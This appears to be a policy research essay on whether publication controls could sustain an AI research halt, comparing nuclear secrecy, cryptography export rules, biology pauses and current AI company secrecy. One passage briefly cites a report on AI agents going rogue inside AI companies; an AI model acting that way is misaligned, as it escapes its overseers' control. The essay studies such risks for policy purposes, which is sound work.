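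The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. In March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, issued a preliminary injunction against the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine argued that the information was already public, and the government replied that nobody had publicly put these concepts together before.

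While the magazine appealed, the government's position weakened. A researcher found detailed weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described a similar design in a letter that a Madison newspaper printed on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

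The lawsuit had also drawn attention to the article and suggested that Morland was broadly right. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the government itself had leaked the secret by trying to suppress his drawings. A government trying to stop an AI paper would have the same difficulty, because a court case would show everyone that the paper was important.

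Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows "born secret" to cover ideas that a private person develops from public sources. Judge Warren's order does not bind other courts. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but it did not rule out every ban on publication. If Congress modelled an AI research law on the Restricted Data rules, it could cite a statute that has survived since 1946, but no higher court decision upholding that statute's use against someone like Morland.

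### How much of the delay came from secrecy?

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* Groves told Congress it would take twenty years. A US intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

The forecasters did not know how much information had leaked, and some also misjudged the supply of uranium. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) says many did not realise that the Soviet Union had 40% of the world's known reserves, or how well it could use German uranium.

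A lack of material seems to have held the Soviets back more than a lack of information. Before the summer of 1945, they had too little heavy water for one type of reactor and too little uranium for the other, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin ordered a full-scale effort that August. His scientists already had a good account of implosion, but their first test took four more years. They had planned for two and a half, and problems with the plutonium reactor added another eighteen months, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. The Americans had needed only about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first test, without anyone else's results to check against. The comparison is rough, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union, but it suggests that a country could have much of the bomb's design and still be years away from building one.

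Political commitment mattered too. In 1944 Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, complained to the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that the work was still unsatisfactory, even though intelligence had been arriving for years. The Soviet government's priorities changed after Hiroshima, which proved to everyone that a bomb could work. Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that this fact had been the only real secret. Groves and other well-informed generals disagreed. They thought secrecy was justified, even if it could not stop anyone permanently, because a country without American know-how would have to spend more time and money.

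Wellerstein sees merit in both positions. He thinks the time the spies saved is very hard to measure, and notes that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material. He also thinks access to written information usually doesn't explain why countries that tried to build a bomb succeeded or failed. In a podcast interview quoted in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, he said it was unclear whether secrecy does "much more than slow things down a little bit". The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young American physicists designed a plausible bomb from public sources, also suggests that secrecy was not the main barrier.

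Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that this is mainly because most governments judged that a bomb was not worth building. Alliances, inspections and the threat of sanctions influenced their decisions. Inspectors could focus on the plants that make highly enriched uranium and plutonium, so the restrictions continued to work after the knowledge had spread.

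The effects of secrecy and scarcity are harder to separate in the German case. German scientists lacked heavy water, but they needed it only because they had the wrong figure for carbon. Secrecy may have worked by leaving that error uncorrected, so that they pursued a scarcer material.

Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the US secrecy system cut off legitimate research, discouraged private investment and gave officials a way to silence critics, yet was relatively ineffective at stopping proliferation. They suggest that excessive secrecy helped accelerate the arms race. Wellerstein accepts that a small delay might be worthwhile if it gives diplomats more time. That argument is weaker for a halt lasting decades, unless some other control can take over once the knowledge has leaked.

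### Which conditions hold for machine learning?

Early fission research involved very few people. When Szilard wrote to Paris, only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment on neutrons, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. Machine learning has far more researchers, and they can post papers online without an editor's permission. Frontier AI is more concentrated because few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those companies already keep many details to themselves. The authorities could probably control what those companies know more easily than what everyone else publishes.

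Nuclear secrets were also fairly easy to recognise. Carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons can be given as a single number, and anyone trying to build a reactor would have known why it mattered. Even so, the two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without noticing its importance. Reviewers of AI research would face this problem much more often, because a small gain in training efficiency looks like any other machine learning result until somebody tries it at scale.

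Machine learning has a physical bottleneck in AI chips, and Robichaud compares computing power to highly enriched uranium and plutonium as a point of control. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and no published paper could make that amount a thousand times smaller. The computing power needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, keeps falling as algorithms improve. Publication control therefore matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because leaked knowledge can also weaken control over chips.

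AI secrets would also be more useful to a thief than nuclear secrets were. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that most technologies require people to put written information into practice, but that the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. The weights of a trained model are much more like the virus than like Fuchs's notes. The Soviet Union needed years of work and new factories to use what Fuchs provided, whereas anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

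## What happened when governments or scientists tried to restrict cryptography and biology?

Cryptography and biology resemble machine learning more than nuclear bomb design does. Research in both fields is fairly cheap, people in many countries can do it, and civilians have good uses for the results. Neither field depends on anything as hard to obtain as plutonium. Governments and scientists have tried to restrain both through patent law, review of papers, export licences, voluntary pauses and conditions on funding. Most of these efforts ended within a few years, but a few lasted decades.

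### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office lets defence agencies see patent applications that might interest them. If an agency head thinks disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep it secret. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations found that the office could not challenge the agency's opinion and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. An inventor who broke an order in the late 1970s risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

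These orders tend to last for years. The committee counted 3,435 in effect in mid-1951. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, gives 6,471 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, when agencies imposed 356 new orders and lifted only 40. Agencies renew most orders every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). In a declared national emergency, no renewal is needed, and an order lasts until six months after the emergency ends (FindLaw, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*). An emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without review until 1979. Some orders outlived their purpose. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in 1970, but the order on its patent application stayed in place until 1975.

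Patent secrecy orders may have lasted partly because they place little burden on most of the people they cover. Many apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, who would have kept them secret anyway. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to private inventors, compared with 39 of 132 in 2017. An inventor can also avoid the system by publishing without seeking a patent. Machine learning researchers often publish their methods or keep them as company secrets, so patent secrecy would miss much of the field.

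### The National Security Agency asks to see papers first

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

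In July 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms export law. Hellman still took part in a conference that October and presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford could more easily defend a professor than a student in court. The government took no action. The following year the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee and one by three engineers in Seattle. It lifted both within months, after protests and press coverage.

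The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried to get a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls. Inman settled for voluntary pre-publication review. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the process. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes or delays and explain them where it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

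By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein thought the scheme suited cryptography because the NSA understood the work and the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The field was far smaller than machine learning, but the NSA still worried that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through.

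Accounts differ on whether the scheme ended. Inman recalled that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Authors may have gradually stopped sending papers without anyone formally abolishing the scheme.

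The scheme began too late to stop the most important ideas. In August 1977, *Scientific American* described RSA, a practical public-key system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report. The NSA had approved the government grant that Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, used to develop it. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that the NSA did not notice the threat.

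### Code as a munition

The US government restricted cryptographic products more successfully than it restricted papers. During the Cold War it classed cryptography as a munition, so each export needed its own licence naming the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that these controls also kept strong encryption scarce inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for a separate version of its products with stronger encryption for customers at home.

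Officials first tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, which was difficult because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. In 1992 they agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work. The government raised the limit to 56 bits in 1998, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. That same year, a digital rights group built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

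Faster computers made the permitted encryption too weak to be useful, so industry pressed for a looser limit. Under an AI halt, the authorities would have to keep tightening their limit on computing and would probably face similar commercial pressure.

Free software was harder to control than commercial products. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys much longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread abroad. A grand jury investigated and then dropped the case without explanation. The rules restricted code on a disk but exempted the same code in print. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in an easily scanned typeface, and the government did not challenge it.

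### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for the paper, the source code and even a set of instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and the district court ruled for him.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" to refuse, and lacked adequate safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

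Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. It applied to source code, which people can read, and left open the status of object code, the form a computer runs. The government also did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, which might have justified a restraint. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling computers and therefore closer to conduct than to speech.

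The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back to the district court without rehearing it. In 2003 the district court ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to continue.

The ruling in the second case stood, but it was narrower. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that national security can outweigh that protection. The court struck down no regulation and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rules. Neither Bernstein's case nor Junger's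 reached the Supreme Court.

The two opinions do not rule out a ban on publishing AI research. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and review by a judge would meet several of Fletcher's objections. Martin's opinion might be the greater obstacle, because it requires the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". Many people would call the danger from superintelligence conjectural until it arrived. Model weights might be easier to restrict than papers, because weights are closer to object code.

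### Why the controls ended

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the United States loosened its restrictions on exporting encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The administration made exporting easier for companies that built in a way for the authorities to recover keys, but it largely dropped this condition in 1998. In January 2000 new rules allowed exports of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained excluded.

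Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change in export policy. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it. Open-source programmers abroad could add encryption to American software. Congress was moving towards a law that would have reduced the administration's power over exports, and the administration kept that power by changing the rules first. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would have strong security only if companies could export it. Chalmers reported that the Defense Department supported the new policy and had written its first draft.

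Diffie and Landau conclude that the cryptography controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Inman later said that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had expected, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first. Low demand may therefore explain some of the controls' apparent success. An AI halt would start under worse conditions, since companies and the public already want more capable AI.

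### Biologists pause their own work

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The request had no legal force, but most researchers seem to have respected it.

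The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded. Private companies were not legally bound, though many said they would comply. As experience suggested that the work was safer than Berg's group had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules from 1979. They remain in force, but exempt many routine experiments.

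Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, although it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Its scientists used the new genetic methods to try to make diseases harder to treat. The convention had no inspections, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

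Berg's group worried about accidents, and the Asilomar rules were never meant to stop such a programme. Scientists who shared that worry had reason to cooperate, but a government that wanted weapons did not. Similarly, under an AI halt, developers could stop because they feared losing control while a government continued in secret for military advantage.

### The flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Both teams had US government funding and submitted their results to leading journals.

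That December the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. It proposed giving the full details to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers while governments tried to arrange this access.

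Nobody found a workable way to restrict the details of the two H5N1 bird flu papers to selected recipients. There was no system for choosing the recipients or stopping them from sharing the details, and US export and freedom-of-information laws complicated any limited release. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The next month the US biosecurity advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its opposition to full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

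The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the government could restrict publication this way. The American encryption cases had also left that power uncertain.

The researchers' own pause went better than the redaction plan. In January 2012 about 40 flu scientists agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year while governments wrote safety rules. They resumed in January 2013 in countries where the rules were ready. The redaction plan failed partly because officials had to invent a distribution system after the papers were written. If an AI halt relied on withholding methods, its administrators would need to decide in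 advance who could see them.

### Control through funding

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily, though the NIH later exempted some projects. The restriction did not cover work with private or foreign money. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review the riskiest proposals individually.

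US policy has continued to work mainly through funding. A broader review policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order calling for its replacement. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities, until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy. The order also called for a plan to govern research that receives no federal money. The lack of such rules had limited the earlier pause.

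### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness. Proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread without limit. They asked researchers not to try to make one and funders not to pay for it. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life and stopped.

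This voluntary moratorium has no end date and is not legally binding. Its great advantage over the other cases is that the scientists acted when mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and no industry depended on them. Biologists still disagree about how far to develop the machinery for making individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Supporters of an AI halt would have to draw a similar line between permitted and restricted research, but with a large industry already in place.

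### Which restraints lasted longest?

| Restraint | Whom it bound | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy orders | Patent applicants | Since 1951 | Still in force |
| NSA review of papers | Volunteers | From 1980 for a decade or more | Growth of the field |
| Encryption export controls | US exporters | About 50 years | Commercial demand and foreign supply |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Volunteers | 7 months | Agreement on safety rules |
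| NIH recombinant DNA rules | Mainly NIH-funded researchers | Since 1976, looser from 1979 | Still in force |
| Redaction of flu papers | Authors and journals, by request | About 3 months | The board's reversal |
| Flu research pause | Volunteers | 1 year | New safety rules |
| US virus funding pause | Federally funded researchers | 3 years | Review of individual projects |
| Mirror life moratorium | Volunteers | Since 2024 | Still in force |

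The restraints that lasted longest had official backing and applied where people needed a patent, an export licence or a grant from the government. They also left most research unrestricted. The NIH rules have lasted half a century because they mostly govern how biologists do experiments, and because the NIH loosened them when the risk looked smaller. In the draft AI treaty's terms, they resemble controlled research more than prohibited research. None of the cases in the table is a precedent for a decades-long ban on a large, profitable line of civilian research.

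Scientists designed most of the voluntary pauses to be temporary, so their short duration is weaker evidence against lasting pauses than it appears. The pauses were meant to allow time to write rules, and they largely did. Among these cases, mirror life is the first real test of whether a voluntary pause can last indefinitely.

An agency can also keep its work secret without preventing others from making the same discoveries. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept this work secret until 1997. By 1977, American academics had independently discovered and published the same ideas.

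## Could machine learning research be kept out of print today?

Governments could probably stop large AI companies from publishing new methods, because those companies already hold back much of what they learn. Controlling everyone else who posts results online would be much harder, and nobody could take back what is already public.

### How results spread

Most machine learning papers first appear as preprints, which authors post online before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Moderators at arXiv, the main archive, check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, and the paper is usually free to read within a few days. Conferences matter more for researchers' careers than for getting papers out quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025 and accepted 5,290.

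Many authors also post their code on GitHub and their trained models on Hugging Face, two large hosting sites, so others can use the models without paying to train them. Scher notes that some computer scientists develop their code in open repositories. Their results can spread before they have written a paper.

Company researchers also spread results by changing jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law bars researchers from taking documents or passing on specific secrets, but they still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone could save a new employer months of experiments. A ban that covered only journals and conferences would miss most of these routes.

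### Stopping new papers and recalling old ones

A government that wants to stop a new paper needs to influence its authors, who are few and have careers to lose, but recalling a published paper would require finding every copy. Anyone can download arXiv's papers in bulk, and cloning a code repository normally copies the project's full history.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights remained easy to find. Meta had good lawyers and was trying to recall only one model. A recall of machine learning research would involve hundreds of thousands of papers in many countries, as well as textbooks and recorded lectures. AI models trained on those papers can also explain the methods.

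Removing papers from the main websites might still hinder casual readers. But a list of papers to remove would show everyone which ones mattered, much as the missing fission papers alerted Soviet physicists. Engineers who maintain permitted AI systems would also need many of them.

Most of the relevant knowledge would already be public when a halt began, so publication controls could protect only the remaining secrets and later discoveries. Scher thinks that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, others would be limited to what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. The remaining secrets would be hard to protect because many are small enough for one person to remember.

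### What companies already withhold

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was an early case. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts how OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. That August, two master's students at Brown University released a replica to show that withholding the model was futile. OpenAI released the largest version in November. Because OpenAI had already published the general method, the episode is weak evidence on whether a company can keep a method secret.

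Later secrecy had more to do with competition. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method and data, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI are now held for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing its transformer papers now.

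Companies also withhold evidence about their own progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

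Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The subject may explain the difference, since competitors would especially like to know how to speed up AI research.

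The most recent case involves results that could be used directly in attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

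### How well does commercial secrecy work?

These cases show that companies can get many employees to keep methods secret for months. Employees sign contracts, and many own shares that would lose value if a competitor caught up. Most of these secrets also only need to last until newer methods replace them. Under a halt, people would have to keep the same secrets for decades, perhaps after losing the jobs and shares that had motivated them.

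Competitors can already learn from a company's products without learning its methods. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes how the three companies began sharing information to detect users who extract results from their models to build competing ones. This practice, a form of distillation, works through the ordinary service that customers pay for. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), advocates warn that treating distillation as theft of intellectual property could in effect restrict open-weight models, including those that developers built independently.

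Secrecy did not stop the independent discovery of public-key cryptography, and AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A halt would reduce this problem if it greatly reduced the number of people looking, but it would not eliminate the problem, because existing AI models could keep helping those who continued. Research could also be stolen, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced government.

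Even a careful announcement reveals something. The companies' joint statement narrows the search for the weaknesses by placing them in the underlying mathematics and ruling out the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Saying too little also does harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the statement came out.

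### How would pre-publication review work?

Scher would require pre-publication review for organisations and researchers likely to do restricted research, either because their lawful work is similar or because they have the necessary skills and equipment. Estimates of the number of people relevant to frontier AI range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

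A duty limited to these people would miss unknown researchers, who can test many ideas on a few chips. The authorities could instead require archives, conferences and code sites to accept only approved work. That would cover more people, but websites around the world would have to cooperate, and authors could still send files to each other privately. Researchers in high-risk fields would also have to stop developing code in public, since a review of the finished work would come too late.

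Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Research Controls division would judge the research. Its reviewers would need to understand frontier research well enough to recognise an important result, so many would have to come from the field they were restricting. They would also see every method that the authorities wanted to hide, which would make them obvious targets for spies. Scher and colleagues suggest using automated classifiers to speed up the review. But a system that could reliably recognise a valuable new training method would need much of the expertise that a halt is meant to contain.

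An AI authority would review far more papers than the few dozen that the National Security Agency reviewed in the early years of its cryptography scheme. Suppose it received 50,000 papers a year and 1% contained restricted research. An automated filter would check them all and send each suspicious one to two experts, who would each spend two days on it. The table compares two settings of the filter, assuming the experts make no mistakes and work 220 days a year.

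| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of restricted papers it catches | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless papers it flags | 5% | 20% |
| Papers for the experts each year | 2,950 | 10,395 |
| Experts needed | 54 | 189 |
| Restricted papers it misses in 20 years | 500 | 100 |

Although the rates are invented, staffing would probably not be the main obstacle, because an international agency could afford 189 reviewers. But even the stricter filter would let through 100 restricted papers in twenty years, and one of them might contain an advance as large as the transformer. The filter would also delay nearly 10,000 harmless papers a year.

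Real experts would make mistakes too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS gave about 880 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees were judging quality rather than danger, but a reviewer under a halt would face a similar task in predicting which results would prove important.

Nobody can recall a paper that reviewers wrongly approve. Reviewers can later release one they wrongly block, but few people will know it exists or press for its release. Reviewers would therefore have good reason to refuse doubtful papers. Deadlines and a right of appeal would help, as would a record of who made each discovery first, which Gregory Breit offered physicists in 1940. Reviewers would also have to consider whether several harmless papers could add up to a restricted method.

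### Export rules and free speech

Governments already restrict the spread of some technical knowledge through export law. In the United States, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if both people are in the same American office. The rule could matter a great deal in AI, where many researchers at American companies and universities are foreign citizens.

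US export controls generally exclude technology that is already public. They also exclude fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons. A university that agreed to hold back AI papers for national security could therefore lose the exclusion, and might then need licences for some foreign students to work on the research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued controls on exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it dropped them in May, before companies had to comply.

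China proposed its own controls in October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to a national catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that the 23 AI entries range from advanced large models to agents. The prohibitions cover, among other things, the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence or central government work.

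The draft leaves two large gaps. It distinguishes transferring a technology from giving people access to a service, so foreigners could still use some Chinese models online, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

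These exemptions make sense for export control, since there is little point in licensing what anyone can read. Under a halt, they would let researchers escape the controls by publishing. Export law also protects one country's lead over others, whereas a halt would have to restrict research at home too. The United States and China would have to show restricted findings to each other's reviewers, which their export rules might forbid.

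Closing the exemption in the United States would mean requiring permission to publish, and courts rarely allow such prior restraints. The encryption cases, including *Bernstein*, did not settle how far national security could justify one. The government has more power over people who have agreed to have their writing reviewed. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. He lost the profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

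Under a halt, Congress could require similar contracts from anyone who wanted a research grant, a licence for controlled research or time on a monitored cluster. Courts might object if the requirement covered most of a civilian field. Even if they allowed it, it would not bind people who signed no contract and worked on their own computers.

### When does publication help defenders?

Opponents of secrecy often argue that publication makes everyone safer, because defenders learn as much as attackers. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made this argument when releasing a language model in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe think the argument works well for software flaws but often fails for AI.

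They argue that publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or who could not use it. It matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need a defence that works and an easy way to get everyone to adopt it.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing nuclear weapons research would help attackers far more than defenders, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

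Shevlane and Dafoe think many AI risks resemble the lock problem, because the weakness is in ordinary social life. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. In tests of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Large technology companies might also discover the relevant methods themselves, in which case they would gain little from publication.

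They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result, and argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The argument covers only security against deliberate misuse, so a paper that slightly helped attackers could still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or the economy.

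The case for withholding research seems stronger under a halt. The main danger would be somebody building a more capable system, and no software update could protect the world from that. A training method that needs less computing would be most useful to groups that have good engineers and a few hidden chips but could not have found the method themselves. Inspectors would need to know about it to adjust their limits on computing, but they could learn about it confidentially.

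A warning can be published without the method behind it. In the cryptography case, a defence already exists, but organisations need time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Publishing the warning gives others a reason to hurry, while publishing the method would mainly help attackers. The authorities under a halt could likewise announce, without explaining why, that the computing limits had to fall.

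### The costs of withholding

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check what AI developers are doing. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to deny the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

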